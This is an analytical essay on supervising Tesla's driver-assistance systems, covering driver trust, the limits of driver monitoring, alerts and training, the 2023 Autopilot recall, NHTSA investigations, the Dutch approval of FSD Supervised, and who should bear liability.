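The aims of increasing trust and supporting control mostly agree when a car is reliable, but they conflict when it isn't, because a good design may then have to make people trust the car less. Suppose a car misses one stop sign in 20, and its driver can't predict which. She should be ready to brake at every sign, and may reasonably decide to drive by hand in town. A display that led her to this decision would have worked, even though it lowered her trust score and her use of the system. The maker shouldn't try to solve the problem by giving the car a friendlier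 voice, but it could also improve the car or stop the automation from running where it fails.

Lowering trust in every situation doesn't calibrate it either. Tesla's warning that its software could do the wrong thing at the worst time applied equally to an empty motorway and a crowded junction, so it couldn't help drivers distinguish between them. Suryana's proposition about keeping drivers constantly aware of possible hazards has the same problem. Constant unease might keep some drivers alert, but it would hide the difference between safe and dangerous moments, and other drivers would probably switch the system off.

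Control requires both calibrated trust and a car that fails in ways the driver can correct. A driver can know exactly how often her car misses stop signs and still have too little time to react when it misses one.

Designers could measure those expectations directly by asking drivers in a simulator, before each stop sign, how likely the car is to stop, then comparing their answers with what it does. A display is better if it makes drivers' predictions more accurate, especially at the signs the car misses, even if they end up trusting the car less.

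## Driver monitoring, training and rules

If a car stops correctly at every stop sign for months, its driver may not be ready to intervene when it misses one. Manufacturers try to prevent this with driver monitoring, which uses sensors and alerts to check whether the driver is attentive and able to take over. Regulators now rely on it heavily. But the sensors measure signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes facing forward, and a driver can show these signs without being ready to act.

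### What the sensors can detect

A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel, and the car reminds the driver to hold the wheel if the force is too low for too long. R028, one of the Delft drivers, often rests one hand on top of the wheel on the highway and makes small corrections, but Autopilot reacts as if nobody were holding the wheel. R051 rests both hands underneath and, when a prompt appears, will "just jiggle the wheel a little bit to make the prompt go away". So the sensor can miss a hand that is on the wheel, and a jiggle clears the prompt whether or not the driver is paying attention.

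A camera facing the driver estimates where their head and eyes are pointing. Unlike a steering torque sensor, it can detect that someone is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. But it can't detect whether the driver has noticed a cyclist ahead, and the software's threshold for attention may be too low. In the San Antonio crash, very brief glances at the road were enough to prevent the Ford from warning its driver.

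The table shows how each sensor would probably respond to four drivers.

| What the driver is doing | Torque sensor | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road with a very light grip | Reminds her | No alert |
| Reading a phone with a hand weighing on the wheel | No alert | Alerts her |
| Facing the road, holding the wheel and thinking about work | No alert | No alert |
| Watching the road, holding the wheel, both feet back from the pedals | No alert | No alert |

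Suryana and colleagues recommend several layers of checks because torque sensing is easy to get round. Extra checks would help with the phone, but probably not with the last two drivers. Neither sensor can show whether a driver knows what her car fails to detect. The most direct test of readiness would be to see whether she steps in when the car makes a mistake, but makers can't safely stage mistakes on public roads.

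### Alerts and how drivers adapt to them

If a driver ignores the first reminder, the car usually escalates. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, the European version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) gives various signals, and the driver has to show that she is attentive. If she is persistently inattentive, she temporarily can't switch the system on.

In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported on a month-long trial of Autopilot's attention warnings. Fourteen drivers set off 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. After the first week, drivers let far fewer warnings escalate.

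The drivers had clearly learned to answer the reminders sooner. They may have become more attentive, or they may have learned R051's jiggle, and counting warnings is not enough to tell which. A better trial would measure how quickly drivers react to an unexpected hazard before and after several weeks of reminders.

False alarms are hard to avoid even with a good monitor. Suppose a driver is inattentive in 50 of 1,000 checks. The monitor catches 90 percent of these, and wrongly flags her in only 5 percent of the other 950. It gives 45 correct alerts and about 48 false ones, so she would be right to think that most of its alerts were mistakes. (These numbers are invented.)

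Drivers who find alerts unhelpful may stop taking them seriously. Some of the Tesla users ignored collision warnings when they judged the distance safe. Other drivers may turn the automation off, as some do when they dislike how it behaves. It may be acceptable for a few irritated drivers to go back to manual driving if the alerts catch those who never look up, but a manufacturer that sells subscriptions has a reason to make the alerts too lenient.

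Designers must also decide what the car should do when a driver never responds. Stopping in a traffic lane could be as dangerous as carrying on. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025 with a driver assistance system engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. The cars may have stopped because the drivers had not responded to alerts, or because of phantom braking or some other fault. Outsiders can't tell which, because Tesla blacked out its account of each crash in the public record.

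### Stricter prompts on highways, lighter ones in cities

Suryana and colleagues propose reminders about hand placement that depend on the road. Drivers would get stricter reminders on highways, where they tend to trust the automation, and fewer in cities, where they already feel at risk and pay attention. The stricter reminders would then come where drivers in the interviews said their attention faded. This would also spare people like R033, who already hold the wheel when using FSD Beta.

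Stricter hands-on-wheel prompts seem sensible on highways, but reducing prompts in cities is riskier because city hazards develop quickly. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver has less than two seconds to react when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. If the driver needs an extra half-second to get their hands back on the wheel, the car covers about seven of those metres in that time.

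The evidence also reflects how the software performed in 2022. Drivers were probably alert in cities partly because FSD Beta made so many mistakes there. As the software improves, they will probably relax in cities too, and a car designed around the 2022 interviews would then give them too few reminders there.

The proposal concerns hands-on-wheel reminders, so a carmaker could relax these in town while still strictly limiting how long a driver may look away. Basing the prompts on the driver might be better still, because someone whose eyes keep wandering needs more reminders on any road. Researchers could compare the two approaches in a simulator, with drivers who have had weeks to get used to a car that drives well in cities.

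### Training and product names

Some drivers know they must supervise but have a poor idea of what can go wrong. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop at Delft with 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The participants thought driving tests were out of date because they examine how well people drive an ordinary car, not how well they supervise an automated one. They suggested modular training, like the continuing education some professions require, and more use of simulators.

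Simulators have an advantage here because drivers can experience a silent failure without getting hurt. Suryana and colleagues similarly suggest practising particular scenarios, including low-risk ones where attention tends to drop. Neither paper tested any training. Training might improve what drivers know without changing how they behave after 300 uneventful journeys.

Names and first impressions seem to affect what drivers believe a system can do. In a 2019 IIHS survey, 48 percent of drivers asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For four other makers' names, the figure was 33 percent or lower. In a 2020 experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, people learned about the same system under one of two invented names, with a briefing that stressed either its abilities or its limits. Those given the more flattering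 name and briefing were more likely to overestimate the system. The experiment changed the name and briefing together, so it can't show which mattered more. Neither study shows how closely people would watch the road after months of ownership.

American authorities have objected for years to the names Tesla gives its driver-assistance systems. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, California passed a law in 2022 that effectively bans Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving. In December 2025, a judge in a case brought by the state's motor vehicle department found that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving was misleading. The *Benavides* appeal also concerns, in part, whether Tesla misled a driver about Autopilot's safety.

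In Europe, Tesla changed the name after objections from Germany's transport ministry. RDW approved "Tesla Assisted Driving" for the car's display, the manual and all other information for drivers. The new name is more accurate and should help new buyers most, since people who have used the system for years have probably formed their opinions from how it drives.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

American carmakers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, investigates problems afterwards. When NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

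Tesla's remedy was a software update that changed the controls. Tesla also promised, in wording reproduced by Teslarati, "eventual suspension from Autosteer use" for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were driving responsibly. Autosteer is the steering part of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, as remedied by the end of 2025. That is a high rate for a recall, but it counts software updates and doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

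In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy for Recall 23V838 was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Letting owners turn off a safeguard against misuse weakens it, because the people most likely to misuse the car can turn it off too.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) also quotes NHTSA's finding that, when it covered the cabin camera, it could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. A driver who covers the camera may therefore get little benefit from the update. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the update.

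### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Two later NHTSA investigations concern the car's behaviour more than the driver's attention. One began in October 2024, after a Tesla using Full Self-Driving struck and killed a pedestrian. It examines how the system performs in sun glare, fog and dust. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars.

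Tesla's FSD software is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and alert the driver. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it failed to do so in time in nine incidents. Tesla later released an update that would have affected only three of them. A driver who was watching closely might have noticed the fog and slowed down. But she could not have known that the cameras were no longer detecting the car ahead, and a warning just before impact would have come too late.

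The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that it covers 2.9 million vehicles and that NHTSA was examining 62 complaints by December. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Regulators say that many of the drivers in these accidents got no warning before the car behaved erratically. Tesla's instruction makes drivers responsible for intervening without ensuring that they have time to react.

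The public can learn little from these files. Land Line counted 55 documents on the visibility investigation's page, and nearly all were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report the same problem with federal crash records. Although makers may have real trade secrets to protect, drivers are supposed to understand the systems they supervise, and they can't learn from crashes when the explanations are secret.

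### Approval under UN Regulation 171

European authorities approve a system before anyone can use it. RDW approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which governs driver control assistance systems. It also used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval involved more than 400 requirements, over 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and more than 4,500 track scenarios.

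Drivers using FSD Supervised may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. RDW bases much of its safety case on this monitoring. It first wrote that the monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". The later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* makes the weaker claim that the system is "at least as safe". Outsiders can't check either claim because RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

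*Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, from the European Transport Safety Council, asks how reliably the driver-monitoring sensors work when the driver is holding something. Holding a coffee cup, for example, makes a hand somewhat less available for steering.

RDW requires monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones. In June, the Dutch said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", a phrase quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. This is encouraging but proves little about deaths. If ordinary drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, they would average 0.12 fatal crashes over 24 million kilometres, and even a system five times as dangerous would more likely than not have none.

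About a dozen countries have followed the Dutch, but France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands, and Sweden objects to a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit. A committee of EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. A rejection would also end the national approvals.

### Safety ratings and continuous assessment

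Ratings can put pressure on carmakers without a change in the law. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation systems, and rated 11 of the 14 systems poor and none good. Its criteria include monitoring of the driver's eyes and hands, escalating alerts, and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has graded assisted driving separately since 2020. A car loses marks if it provides a lot of assistance but does little to keep the driver engaged, or if its marketing is misleading. That seems right for Level 2, where more assistance can make a driver less ready to intervene.

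The table compares what each scheme examines. Some of the entries are a matter of judgement.

| Scheme | Driver's attention | Ability to intervene | Car's behaviour | Driver's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Autopilot recall | Yes | Indirectly | Little | Partly, by reducing confusion about modes |
| NHTSA visibility investigation | No | Partly, through the timing of warnings | Yes | No |
| NHTSA traffic-law investigation | No | Partly, through missing warnings | Yes | No |
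| Dutch approval under Regulation 171 | Yes | Partly, by checking that hands are free | Yes | Partly, through the name and manual |
| IIHS safeguard ratings | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Euro NCAP grading | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, through marketing |
| Delft workshop proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through training |

None of the existing schemes directly tests whether ordinary owners know what their car can't do. The Delft workshop came closest by proposing continuous driver assessment, with regular check-ins or performance tests that would change as the software changed. Its participants also wanted a continuing safety certificate for the car, so that an update couldn't make the car harder to supervise without anyone noticing.

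Europe already has some checks on the software. An authority tests every update before Tesla releases it and can refuse it, and Tesla sends monthly reports to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. There are far fewer checks on drivers. Tesla used safety scores to choose who could join FSD Beta, but those scores measured how well people drove by hand, which is a different skill from supervising an automated system. Lockouts respond to how drivers behave on the road, but they can't show whether a driver would recognise a failure.

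The workshop's ideas need much more work before they could become rules. Calvert and Zgonnikov report general agreement among 11 invited people, who didn't rank their proposals or estimate the costs. Retesting millions of drivers after every major update would be expensive and unpopular. A short test in the car might be more realistic. Before using a new version, a driver could watch a few clips and say where she would take over.

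### Whether responsibility should move to the maker

RDW's approval rests on the idea that strict monitoring can make constant supervision workable. This idea has some merit. A camera that reliably caught long glances away from the road would probably have warned the San Antonio driver, who had responded quickly to earlier prompts. Most drivers would also rather look up than lose the feature.

Suryana and colleagues argue that makers should reconsider how quickly they expect drivers to take back control, and that giving drivers moral responsibility isn't enough to keep them vigilant. They cite Hansson and colleagues, who see an ethical problem in systems that encourage over-reliance but require uninterrupted supervision, and Banks and colleagues, who question whether it is fair to blame drivers for failures caused by the design of these systems.

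One alternative is to hold the maker responsible, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for crashes that an authorised self-driving car causes in self-driving mode. Before a car is authorised, tests must show that it is at least as safe as a careful human driver. The government planned to start the system in 2026 but has postponed it to late 2027. The Act doesn't shift responsibility in the same way for Level 2 cars, so a driver supervising a Tesla would still be responsible for its driving.

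Extending the same rule to Level 2 would give makers a strong reason to fix known weaknesses. It would also assign responsibility to those who know how the system works, as the tracing condition requires. But it could weaken drivers' motive to watch the road, even though Level 2 cars still need them to. Liability also doesn't itself make a car better at driving, so a Tesla that can't see through fog could still hit the car ahead.

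Dividing responsibility between the driver and the maker therefore seems better for now. The driver would be responsible for ignoring a clear warning or defeating the sensors. The maker would be responsible for weaknesses it knew about and hadn't explained, and for monitoring that didn't work. This division doesn't settle the case of a driver who watches the road with her hands off the wheel, passes every check, and still doesn't brake in time. Existing rules mostly hold her responsible. The case for shifting responsibility to the maker is probably strongest here, because the maker decided both how the car would drive and how much attention was enough.
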